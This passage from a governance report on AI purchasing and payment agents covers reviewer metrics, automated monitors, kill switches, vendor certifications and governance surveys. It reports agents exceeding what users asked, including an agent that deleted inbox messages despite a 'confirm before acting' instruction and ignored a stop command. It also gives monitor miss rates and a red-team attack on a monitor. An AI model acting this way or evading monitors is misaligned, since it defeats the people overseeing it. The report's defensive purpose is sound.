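*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, suggests capping reviewers' workload and tracking their approvals per hour, the time they spend on each decision, how often they override the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. Most of this data is already in the approval system's records.

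A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a manager is checking orders carefully. If the manager approved all 600 large orders in a month, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the manager may have missed them. The committee can have a second buyer review 50 of those orders without being told that they were approved. If the second buyer would have refused three, that suggests the manager is missing bad orders.

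**Time per decision** is a good way to spot rushed approvals. Thirty approvals in the four minutes before the office closes are enough evidence on their own. It cannot prove that a manager reviewed a request carefully, because the manager can leave the request open on the screen while doing something else.

**Planted errors** are the most direct test of whether a manager's approval works as a control. The platform team adds a few bad orders to the manager's queue, marked so that the ordering system will never send them. One might be for laptops at twice the usual price, and another from a vendor whose name differs by one letter from a familiar one. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays.

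If the team plants 20 bad orders over a quarter and the manager catches 15, the catch rate is 75%, and the true rate probably lies between 51% and 91%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a catch rate as low as the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, but too wide to distinguish a fair reviewer from a very good one. The team should also count the good orders that the manager refused, because a reviewer who is afraid of missing a bad order can get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything.

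The committee should also look at what happened to refused orders. If half of them went through after a director called, the manager lacks the authority the OCC describes. Asking reviewers how they feel about their work reveals much less. In Yan's study, participants reported a high level of control under all three permission designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

When results are poor, the first thing to check is the approvers' workload, and the second is what their screen shows them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what would change in the code, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without careful review. The manager could similarly see the employee's request beside the order. Asking fewer, larger questions may also get each one more attention, as Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented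 but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste. An approved plan is also useful only if a gate confirms that the agent's later actions match it.

Even good reviewers can get worse at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. A purchasing manager who hasn't negotiated a price for two years is less likely to spot a bad one, so it makes sense for reviewers to keep placing some orders themselves.

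### Automated monitors and their own errors

Where people can't keep up, a company can have a second AI model check each action. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) accepted that continuous human monitoring of individual agent decisions becomes impractical as agents multiply, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026). It recommended supplementing human monitoring with AI that alerts people when an agent goes outside set limits, while the institution remains accountable. For agents that move money, the FSB still wanted human approval above a threshold value.

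Anthropic's experiment gives the strongest support for automated monitors. Its monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, so adding a human reviewer after it would have made almost no difference in that setting.

Anthropic's other results show why a monitor needs its own assurance. The company collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the monitor missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, an employee who writes "get the new team set up" has not clearly agreed to ten computer screens and a coffee machine,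 and software could interpret the message either way.

Monitors also involve a tradeoff between missing overreaching actions and blocking ordinary ones. The fast first stage of Anthropic's check missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If those rates held for the purchasing agent's 400 daily orders, the first stage alone would wrongly stop 34 of them, and both stages together would wrongly stop one or two. The people who accepted the residual risk should choose between these settings. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

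A monitor that only refers actions to a person depends on that person to reject the ones that shouldn't go ahead. In another of Yan's groups, a model correctly referred all seven actions that went too far, but the participants approved 46% of them.

The monitor should also be hard for the agent to influence. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, and the web pages and files the agent has opened, from what its check reads, so that the agent's arguments and any instructions hidden in that content can't influence the result. A company buying a monitor should ask whether it excludes the same material and whether it runs on the same model as the agent, because two systems using the same model could share blind spots.

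The monitor is also a model, so the company has to test it as thoroughly as the agent. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its monitor, and after repairs the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A company can send the same planted orders to its manager and its monitor so that the committee can compare the two directly.

The monitor also needs checking, and at some point a person must do it rather than another monitor. The gate can enforce the exact limits, while the monitor looks for problems such as the unrequested support contract. A buyer can review a small sample of what the monitor allows. This arrangement leaves the manager time for the 30 large orders.

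### Stopping an agent

A person on the loop needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" on a real inbox. The agent deleted messages anyway and did not stop when told to. A stop instruction typed into a chat is weak because, like a spending limit in the model's instructions, it works only if the model follows it. Withdrawing the agent's access to the ordering system works whatever the model does next.

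Some stops have to be automatic because a person would react too late. Claude Code's check returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The purchasing agent could halt after three refused orders in a row, or when the day's total reaches twice the normal amount.

Halting an agent can also cause harm. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a February discussion among financial firms and other members of the consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair. Some members asked whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for instance if shutting off one system impeded payments across the whole financial system. They also thought agents might act too quickly for existing escalation and stop procedures. These concerns conflict, because a faster stop leaves less time to find out what else it will halt.

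Stops of different sizes reduce the problem. For the payment agent, the company could first block payments to new or changed bank accounts, then have the agent prepare payments without sending them, and withdraw all access only if that fails. A single switch for the shared platform would halt every agent on it, including those working properly. The agent must also stop cleanly. If it is stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. Under Article 14, the stop function of a high-risk system should bring it to a halt in a safe state.

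The reviewer also needs permission to use the stop switch. Reid and colleagues include the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions among their controls. Any buyer should be able to halt orders for paper, since a wrong decision delays the orders by only an afternoon. The decision to halt a bank's customer payments belongs to a senior person who is on duty whenever the agent runs, because a needless halt could hurt thousands of people.

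The capacity calculation also applies to the fallback. The payment agent would take over the 300 invoices that three clerks now pay each day. If the company keeps one clerk, who can pay about 100 a day, 1,000 invoices will be waiting after five days without the agent. National Law Review lists tested fallback processes among the OCC's suggested controls for agents. This company's test should last longer than an hour because the backlog starts small and grows every day.

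## Can outside audits and certificates replace a company's own checks?

So far the company has run its own purchasing agent, with its own gate and logs. Many companies instead rent an agent from a software vendor, which runs the model, the logs and often the spending check. The buyer usually can't examine the vendor's code, so the vendor sends reports and certificates from outside assessors. These can save the buyer a lot of work checking the vendor's systems, but they can't show that the agent stays within the buyer's own EUR 5,000 limit, because the assessors never tested that limit.

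### What each document covers

#### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. Licensed independent accountants assess the controls against criteria set by the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation. It matters a great deal for an agent that places orders, but a vendor can leave it out of the report.

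A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, usually between three months and a year. If the vendor's spending check had been off for eleven working days in March, a Type 1 report dated 31 March would not show it. A Type 2 report for the year might, if the accountant looked at that month's software changes.

SOC 2 predates AI agents and does not specifically address their risks, such as instructions hidden in a supplier's e-mail. The AICPA is consulting on new criteria until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

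#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certifier assesses the management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and internal reviews. The certificate is valid for three years. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certifier returns every year for an audit that takes about a third as long as the first.

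Koch's point that a company can satisfy this standard while its agent has no effective limit applies to vendors too. EthicAI, a British firm that assesses companies' use of AI, made a similar point to the Financial Stability Board. Its *Response to Consultation* argued that ISO/IEC 42001 does not test whether human oversight of a specific model works. EthicAI would gain from demand for closer assessments, but Sensiba, an accounting firm that certifies companies to the standard, also writes that it does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

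#### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, launched AIUC-1 in 2025, which covers individual agents. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

For an AIUC-1 certificate, an audit firm collects evidence, including production code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026). AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts and issues the certificate, according to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm in the scheme. The tests also cover unsafe tool calls, meaning actions beyond the agent's intended scope. A certificate lasts 12 months, provided AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified vendor.

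By late 2026 the certified companies included the automation company UiPath and, according to the accounting firm KPMG, Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable and one of KPMG's own agents. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, is the closest to the purchasing agent. It announced its certificate on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A month earlier the AICPA had joined AIUC in offering an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), which combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

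Most of these adopters sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to hold a certificate. Their announcements show that the scheme is spreading among vendors, but not that certified agents cause fewer losses.

#### The Cloud Security Alliance's registry

The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR, a public register of the security controls that cloud and AI providers say they have. Some entries rest on a questionnaire the provider filled in and others on an outside audit, so buyers have to check which kind they are reading. The register accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and since June 2026 listed providers can also display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, so the mark and the STAR listing are not independent assessments of an agent.

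### Reading the reports on a rented agent

Suppose the company replaces its purchasing agent with one that it rents, and in December 2026 the vendor sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 September. The company first needs to check whether the report covers the agent. If the vendor launched the agent in August and the report describes only the vendor's older catalogue software, the accountant has not examined the agent.

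A vendor may exclude its own suppliers from the report, which accountants call the carve-out method. Here the vendor has excluded the cloud company that hosts the software and the developer whose model the agent uses, so the accountant has not tested either supplier's controls.

The section on tests lists exceptions, cases where a control did not work as described. Here the accountant examined 25 software changes and found two that nobody had approved. An accountant can give a favourable overall opinion despite exceptions like these, and many readers read only the opinion. With a random sample of 25, the true share of unapproved changes could be between about 1% and 26%. The buyer should ask what the two changes altered, since a new colour on a web page matters less than an edit to the spending check.

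The report also lists controls that the customer must run, which in this case are setting the spending limit, deciding who may change it and removing the accounts of staff who leave. The accountant's conclusion assumes that customers do all of this. If the vendor's default setting is no limit and the customer never enters one, the agent can spend without limit even though the vendor's report is accurate.

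Finally, the report covers nothing after 30 September. For the months since then, a vendor often provides a signed bridge letter stating that nothing important has changed. The accountant does not sign it, so it is only the vendor's own claim.

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the AIUC-1 standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the assessors will look at. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers should also look closely at the tests for safety and society, because documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements.

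The version of the standard matters too, because AIUC revises it every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. A buyer whose agent takes orders by telephone would want a certificate for that version or a later one.

A buyer can learn little from the number of tests alone. UiPath announced that evaluators had put its products through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. It named three products, so an even split would give each fewer than about 700, spread over several kinds of risk. The announcement doesn't include the number of failures. A buyer needs to know that number, and whether any scenario resembled a supplier trying to sell the buyer unwanted support contracts.

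### What the buyer can skip and what it must test

Vendors and assessors argue that outside assurance saves every buyer from running the same tests. Schellman says that one-off risk assessments slow procurement, and so does Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026). Both companies sell into this market, but the argument holds for tests whose results would be the same for every customer. If 200 companies rent an agent and testing it thoroughly for attacks takes 100 hours, separate tests would take 20,000 hours. Many buyers would also do them badly because they have nobody who knows how to attack an agent.

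The savings end where buyers differ from one another. Each has its own limits, ordering system and approvers.

| Question about the rented agent | What an outside document can supply | What the buyer still tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor's staff misuse the buyer's data? | SOC 2 Type 2, if the period and system fit | Whether its own former employees have lost access |
| Does the vendor manage its AI work sensibly? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether this agent is within the certificate's scope |
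| Can a hostile message mislead the agent? | AIUC-1 test results | Attacks hidden in offers like those its own suppliers send |
| Does the EUR 5,000 limit hold? | Nothing about this buyer's settings | Forbidden and split orders, through every route to its ordering system |
| Did any order bypass the check? | Nothing | The vendor's log against its own record of orders |
| Does the agent choose what staff asked for? | General error rates, at best | Trials with its own employees' requests |
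| Can the buyer stop the agent? | A description of the vendor's stop function | Withdrawing the agent's account from its own ordering system |

Most of these tests take hours, and the trials take a few days. The buyer can also depend less on the vendor by keeping the EUR 5,000 check in its own ordering system, where it can examine the check at any time and an error in the vendor's software cannot switch it off.

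In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance similarly asks auditors to check whether buyers assess their own settings and the risks that providers have not fully reduced.

### When the vendor changes the agent

A rented agent often depends on several companies. The vendor writes the purchasing software, rents the model from a developer and runs everything on a third company's servers. The buyer has a contract only with the vendor, which may get little notice of a new model version.

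Like the company's own trials, a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose AIUC tests the agent on 1 March and the vendor changes the model on 2 March. The next quarterly test may be 13 weeks away. At 400 orders a working day, the agent could place 26,000 orders before anyone from the scheme tests the new version. Quarterly tests are better than annual ones, which could leave the new model untested for a year.

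The way a company uses an agent can also change. EthicAI warned that an agent's certified scope can become a "potentially stale label" if companies do not compare it with what the agent now does. A buyer might rent the agent to order stationery, then let another department use it to hire contractors a year later. The certificate would no longer match the agent's use, even if the vendor had changed nothing.

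### Terms to put in the contract

The contract can require the vendor to provide what a certificate leaves out. Mayer Brown advises banks to define the agent's authority in the contract, including what the agent may not do and the exact threshold at which it must stop and ask a person. For the purchasing agent, the contract could state that the agent orders only from listed suppliers, holds any request above EUR 5,000 for approval and never edits the supplier list. The vendor could not then argue that an order from an unlisted supplier was a reasonable choice.

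The Cloud Security Alliance asks whether a buyer has a process for reviewing a vendor's new model versions, and a fallback if one goes wrong. A buyer could also ask the vendor for 30 days' notice of a new version and the right to stay on the old one while it repeats its trials. Some vendors cannot promise this because the model's developer may withdraw the old version. The buyer could then ask for as much notice as the vendor receives and the right to pause the agent without paying.

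Audit rights need to be realistic. A vendor with thousands of customers won't let each of them inspect its offices. It can more easily agree to supply the full audit report and the latest test results, let customers export their logs, and let them test their own copy of the agent by attacking it. The contract needs to permit these attacks explicitly because many software contracts forbid customers to attack the service.

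Mayer Brown suggests separating the vendor's duty to report incidents from its duty to pay compensation. The parties may agree that the vendor must report every breach of the agent's limits but compensate the buyer only for serious ones. If the agent buys EUR 40 of paper from an unlisted supplier, the loss is trivial, but the buyer still needs to know because the same fault could let through a EUR 4,000 order.

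The vendor should also name its own suppliers and get similar promises from them. The Alliance wants buyers to also check the companies that provide the model and the application, and wants vendors to supply evidence that they have fixed known problems. Before signing, the buyer should know that a small vendor may have little power to get better terms from a large model developer.

Even a good contract helps mostly after a loss. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the agent costs EUR 60,000 a year, that cap would cover about 3% of the EUR 1.85 million the agent could commit in one day.

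### Assessors that the vendor pays

Vendors pay for their own SOC 2 reports and certificates, and they choose the assessor. An assessor that finds too many faults may lose the next contract. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but somebody else checks those auditors. The PCAOB, for example, inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

Some of the other documents have similar arrangements. SOC 2 assessors are licensed accountants who must follow their profession's rules. For ISO/IEC 42001, national bodies accredit certifiers, and a separate standard sets requirements for the certifiers' competence and impartiality, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

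AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, and it does check them. Sensiba, for example, had to carry out an audit under AIUC's observation before it received full accreditation. But no outside body accredits AIUC. Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most consequential question about the scheme, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help a client close gaps before they test its agent, while Schellman acts only as an assessor.

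Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself. The description of *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode in which AIUC's co-founder and a Schellman auditor explain the scheme, mentions insurance through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, so others may carry part of the risk.

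The comparison with credit ratings also has a limit. A company can test its rented agent at any time by giving it a forbidden order, while an investor in 2007 had little chance of testing a complicated bond.

In August 2026 Deloitte (2026) announced services that combine advice on AI controls with assurance over them. A firm that did both for the same client would face another conflict of interest, the same one internal auditors face when they test limits they chose. Independence rules restrict this for accountants, and a buyer can ask the vendor whether the firm that signed the report also helped build the controls.

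#### The dispute over Delve

Compliance-automation software collects evidence from a vendor's systems, such as access lists and settings, and organises it for an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, which supplies such software, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. The reports covered SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for information security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the allegations as unproven. Inc. reports that Delve disputes them and says its reports look alike because they use standard industry templates.

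Whatever the truth of that case, IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. The risk extends beyond SOC 2, since Drata's compliance software now supports AIUC-1.

Auditors commonly use templates, so two legitimate reports may describe a password rule in the same words. But their sample sizes, dates and exceptions should differ, because those come from testing a particular company. The buyer can look for these details, ask the audit firm whether it issued the report, and check that the firm is licensed. The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy has published guidance for accountants on the ethics risks of working with tool providers on SOC reports, so a buyer can reasonably ask how the auditor handled those risks.

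### What insurers ask for

AIUC links its insurance for agents to its own certificate. Other insurers' requirements are less settled. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, the industry is still deciding how far to cover AI-related risks. An AIUC-1 certificate may not lower a company's premium, and its existing policy may not cover an agent's mistakes.

The buyer also needs to know who holds the policy. The vendor's insurance may protect the vendor against claims but pay nothing directly to a buyer whose agent ordered EUR 200,000 of the wrong chairs. The buyer's own policy may treat that order as an authorised purchase, because the agent had permission to place it. Before the agent goes live, the buyer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy would cover such an order. It should also describe its controls accurately when it applies for cover, since an insurer may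 refuse a claim if the buyer said that a person approves every large order and the logs contain large orders that nobody approved.

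## How wide is the gap between documented and enforced controls?

Researchers who study how companies govern AI, like insurers, mostly have to trust companies' own descriptions of their controls. Most of these researchers use questionnaires, and the answers suggest a wide gap, because many more companies report written policies than report controls that keep running after launch. But none of the researchers tested a limit by sending a forbidden order, and companies that sell AI or governance products paid for most of the surveys.

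### UK financial firms

The most reliable survey comes from two regulators, which have no products to sell. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports the fourth survey by the Bank and the FCA on the subject. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

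Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They also reported how much their agents could do:

- 80% used agents to support decisions.
- 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

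The groups overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The sample was 105 firms, so 2% is two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. An agent that pays invoices would therefore be unusual in British finance.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of the firms surveyed had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84% had a central forum for governance or model risk. Most also assigned formal accountability, usually to business leaders and executives. Firms widely reported pre-launch controls, such as human approval and vendor checks, but only around half reported each of three controls that matter after launch: ongoing monitoring, periodic review, and tests for data leaks.

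About 99 of the 105 firms had a policy, and roughly 50 monitored their systems after launch. Of the survey results, this difference of more than 40 percentage points probably comes closest to measuring the gap within one group of firms. It is still a rough measure, because a firm that monitors nothing may have a gate that holds every large payment, and a firm that monitors one system in thirty might still report that it monitors its systems. The lack of monitoring matters mainly because a firm's approval check could fail, as the purchasing agent's did in March, and the firm might never find out.

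The firms knew much less about systems they had bought. For AI they built, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Bought systems made up 53% of those the firms rated highly material, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for third-party systems. Firms were therefore relying on vendors' documents for many of their most important systems.

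Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The share of firms can't be read as a share of agents, because the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents might each run one agent or hundreds. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them reason both to check their facts and to sound careful.

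#### Banks in 31 countries

A survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft points to a wider gap. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 26% of the banks had no dedicated policy on AI model risk, so about 74% had one. Only 18% said their governance processes were fully operational and embedded, and 42% had no defined kill switch for a model that crosses its limits.

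Of the banks surveyed, 92% had at least one large language model outside formal governance. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI products to banks. The question also counts a bank that governs 99 of its 100 models the same as one that governs none. If each model had a 5% chance of being ungoverned, independently of the others, a bank with 50 models would have a 92% chance of having at least one ungoverned model.

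### Avanade's 3,600 managers

Avanade, a technology consultancy, published a much larger survey in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers in seven sectors across North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific and Japan. All worked at companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

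The managers answered questions about five kinds of AI, including chatbots, predictive models and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of steps). For each kind, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval.

That result doesn't show a failure, because the purchasing agent also places most of its orders without review, and the finance director approved that arrangement. The survey did not establish whether the managers' systems would stop an action outside the defined rules.

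Other answers relate more directly to the gap. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility into, control over or track of agents' permissions. Of all the managers, 32% believed people were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of.

The headline figure, that 87% want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, is less useful because few managers would say their company's controls need no improvement. Avanade would also gain from selling the improvement.

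### Why 2% and 56% can both be true

Only 2% of the British firms had broadly autonomous agents, yet more than half of the managers Avanade surveyed said that their AI could act without routine review. The apparent contradiction goes away when particular systems are placed in the two surveys' categories, as the table does for five systems. The placements are this report's interpretation of the published categories, not the regulators' or Avanade's.

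| System | Bank of England and FCA category | Acts without routine review, in Avanade's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that suggests vendors to a buyer | Decision support | No |
| A script that copies approved invoices into the accounts | Probably none, because it is not an agent | Yes |
| The purchasing agent, for orders up to EUR 5,000 | Acts within predefined rules | Yes |
| The purchasing agent, for larger orders | Needs approval for certain actions | No |
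| An agent that decides what the company needs and buys it | Broad autonomy | Yes |

Avanade's question covers three of these systems, while the regulators' 2% covers only the last. Avanade's 54% to 59% is better compared with the 46% of British firms whose agents carried out actions within predefined rules, and that comparison removes most of the contradiction.

Some of the remaining difference comes from who answered the surveys. The regulators asked firms, while Avanade asked managers about their own teams. A head of purchasing knows that small orders go out unreviewed but may not know what the gate checks. A risk department answering a regulator's questionnaire knows which agents were approved but may have missed the one that a sales team connected last month.

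British financial firms may also be more cautious than large companies elsewhere. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables described second-line risk functions that were wary of AI. Old technology may hold banks back too. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* reports a March 2026 survey of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks, in which 77% said legacy systems significantly limited their ability to adopt AI. Only 10% to 13% of the banks fully automated routine work such as processing standing orders. SaaScada has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells banking software that would replace those systems. Still, a bank whose staff process standing orders by hand probably won't let an agent start payments soon.

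Caution in finance can't be the whole explanation. A June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, while the regulators found 2% in the same industry. The Alliance and the regulators almost certainly meant different things by autonomy.

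They may also have meant different things by "agent". According to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, the Bank of England itself has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. Many of those are probably small assistants that search documents or draft text. A company that counts them will report many agents and little autonomy, while a company that counts only systems with access to live records will report few agents and a lot of autonomy.

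### How many companies call their governance mature

Other surveys ask companies to rate their own governance. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* covers one that OneTrust, which sells governance software, published in September 2026. In that survey, 17% of respondents chose the highest level of maturity, with governance embedded by design. Some 47% said their organisations encouraged the use of agents with defined oversight and controls in place. Another 40% said their organisations encouraged it while controls were still developing, so many of them may be repeating the mistake the FCA criticised, of adding governance after deployment.

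About three-quarters of respondents were confident that they could carry out the survey's governance activities, yet only 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined across the AI lifecycle. That standard is demanding, since a company with a clear owner for every running agent could miss it by having no plan for retiring them. Even so, the contrast suggests that confidence is poor evidence of control. Similarly, in IBM's September survey, nearly every executive reported board-level responsibility, but few agreed on who answers for an agent's harm.

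Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Close to three-quarters of their companies planned to deploy agents within two years, and 21% of those had a mature model for governing them. Many of the other 79% had no agents yet, and a company that planned its first one for 2027 had little reason to have a mature model in 2025, so 79% is not the share that were running agents without proper controls. The survey is also more than a year old, and Deloitte sells advice on AI controls.

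OneTrust's 17%, the 18% among banks and Deloitte's 21% are similar, but they are weak evidence that about a fifth of companies have enforced controls. Each figure is the share of respondents who placed their company at the top of a scale, and each respondent had to decide what "mature" or "embedded" meant. The figures would be just as close if roughly a fifth of people chose the top answer on such scales whatever the subject.

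### Counting incidents

Incident counts look more objective than ratings of maturity, but they depend on what a company counts and what it notices.

According to Help Net Security, nearly half of the respondents in the OneTrust report had at least one incident in the past year in which AI took an unapproved action. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 enterprise leaders commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 88.4% of organisations had experienced at least one agent-related security incident. IBM's June study reported an average of 54 incidents a year.

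Suppose the purchasing agent orders a support contract that nobody requested, and a buyer cancels it. IBM would count this as an incident, because it defined an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that needed human correction. OneTrust's respondents would probably call it an unapproved action, though some might not because the order was within the agent's limits. Few people would call it a security incident. If the buyer never notices the contract, it appears in none of the counts.

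#### What the average of 54 implies

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) has enough detail to test how plausible 54 is. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed the 2,000 executives between January and April 2026. Their organisations averaged about 33,500 employees. They expected to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies they already had about 1,200.

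The study also assumes that each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At just 100 a day over 250 working days, 1,200 agents would make 30 million decisions a year, so 54 incidents would mean that people had to correct about one decision in 550,000. By comparison, a single purchasing agent that gets one order in 1,000 wrong would produce about 100 wrong orders a year.

The most likely explanation for much of the difference is that companies don't notice most errors. Osterman Research found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity, and a company can't count the mistakes of agents it doesn't know about. IBM's average is therefore better read as a minimum. Many of the 1,200 agents may also do very little, and companies may record only the incidents that caused trouble.

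The surveys roughly agree on severe incidents, which are harder to miss. In IBM's study, the average organisation had about nine incidents a year that took more than four hours to contain, and 37% of these exposed data or breached security. That is about three a year, which makes Osterman Research's 88.4% figure less surprising.

### IBM's claim about built-in controls

IBM's figure of 25% fewer incidents at organisations with built-in controls is evidence that enforcement reduces harm, but nobody inspected those organisations' systems. To classify the organisations, IBM used structural equation modelling, a statistical technique that estimates something nobody can observe directly, here the maturity of governance, from several answers that should reflect it. IBM used seven:

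- ownership
- access controls
- monitoring of activity
- ways to override an agent
- risk assessment before launch
- procedures for rolling back changes
- formal governance frameworks

A company can have an owner, a risk assessment and a formal framework entirely on paper. A company with excellent documents but weak enforcement could therefore score fairly well, and the model can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of careful paperwork.

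The group that IBM compares with its peers also had to meet criteria for financial discipline and ease of moving work between cloud providers, so good management in general may explain part of the difference. The IBM Institute for Business Value cautions that its associations do not prove direct causality.

IBM also reports that organisations with built-in control deployed 16 times as many agents, which gives another reason to doubt the effect. If both figures compare the same groups, the better-governed companies had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Differences in what the companies call an agent or record as an incident could easily produce such an extraordinary result.

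Monitoring creates an error in the other direction, because companies that watch their agents closely find more incidents. This makes their controls look worse than they are, so the real benefit could be larger than 25%. Controls should also have some benefit because an order that the gate refuses can't become an incident. IBM is probably right that controls help, but its 25% figure isn't reliable enough to put in a budget.

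A company could test the claim by moving a randomly chosen half of its agents behind a gate and counting incidents the same way in both halves. It would need about 390 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 25% at the usual 5% significance level. At 54 incidents a year, that would take more than seven years, so several companies would have to pool their results.

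### What supervisors and experimenters have seen

Supervisors can ask for records and question the people who run a system, so their observations deserve more weight than questionnaire answers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervisory work, its contact with industry, and two programmes in which firms try out AI with its support, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox.

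The FCA observed that some firms deployed AI before they had clear governance. Most surveys are designed to find a different gap, in which a firm has a policy but no working control.

According to National Law Review, some firms assumed that their AI's output was clear to customers without checking whether different groups understood it. One firm did test new wording for its complaint replies on a sample of customers, who found it clearer. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA raised concerns about firms that exaggerate the accuracy or reliability of their AI. Firms that exaggerate to customers may well do the same in surveys.

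The observations show that these failures happen in regulated firms, but not how often, since "some firms" could mean three or thirty. The selection of firms could also make the failures look rarer or more common than they are. Firms that volunteer for a testing programme are probably more careful than average, while supervisors tend to look hardest where they already suspect a problem.

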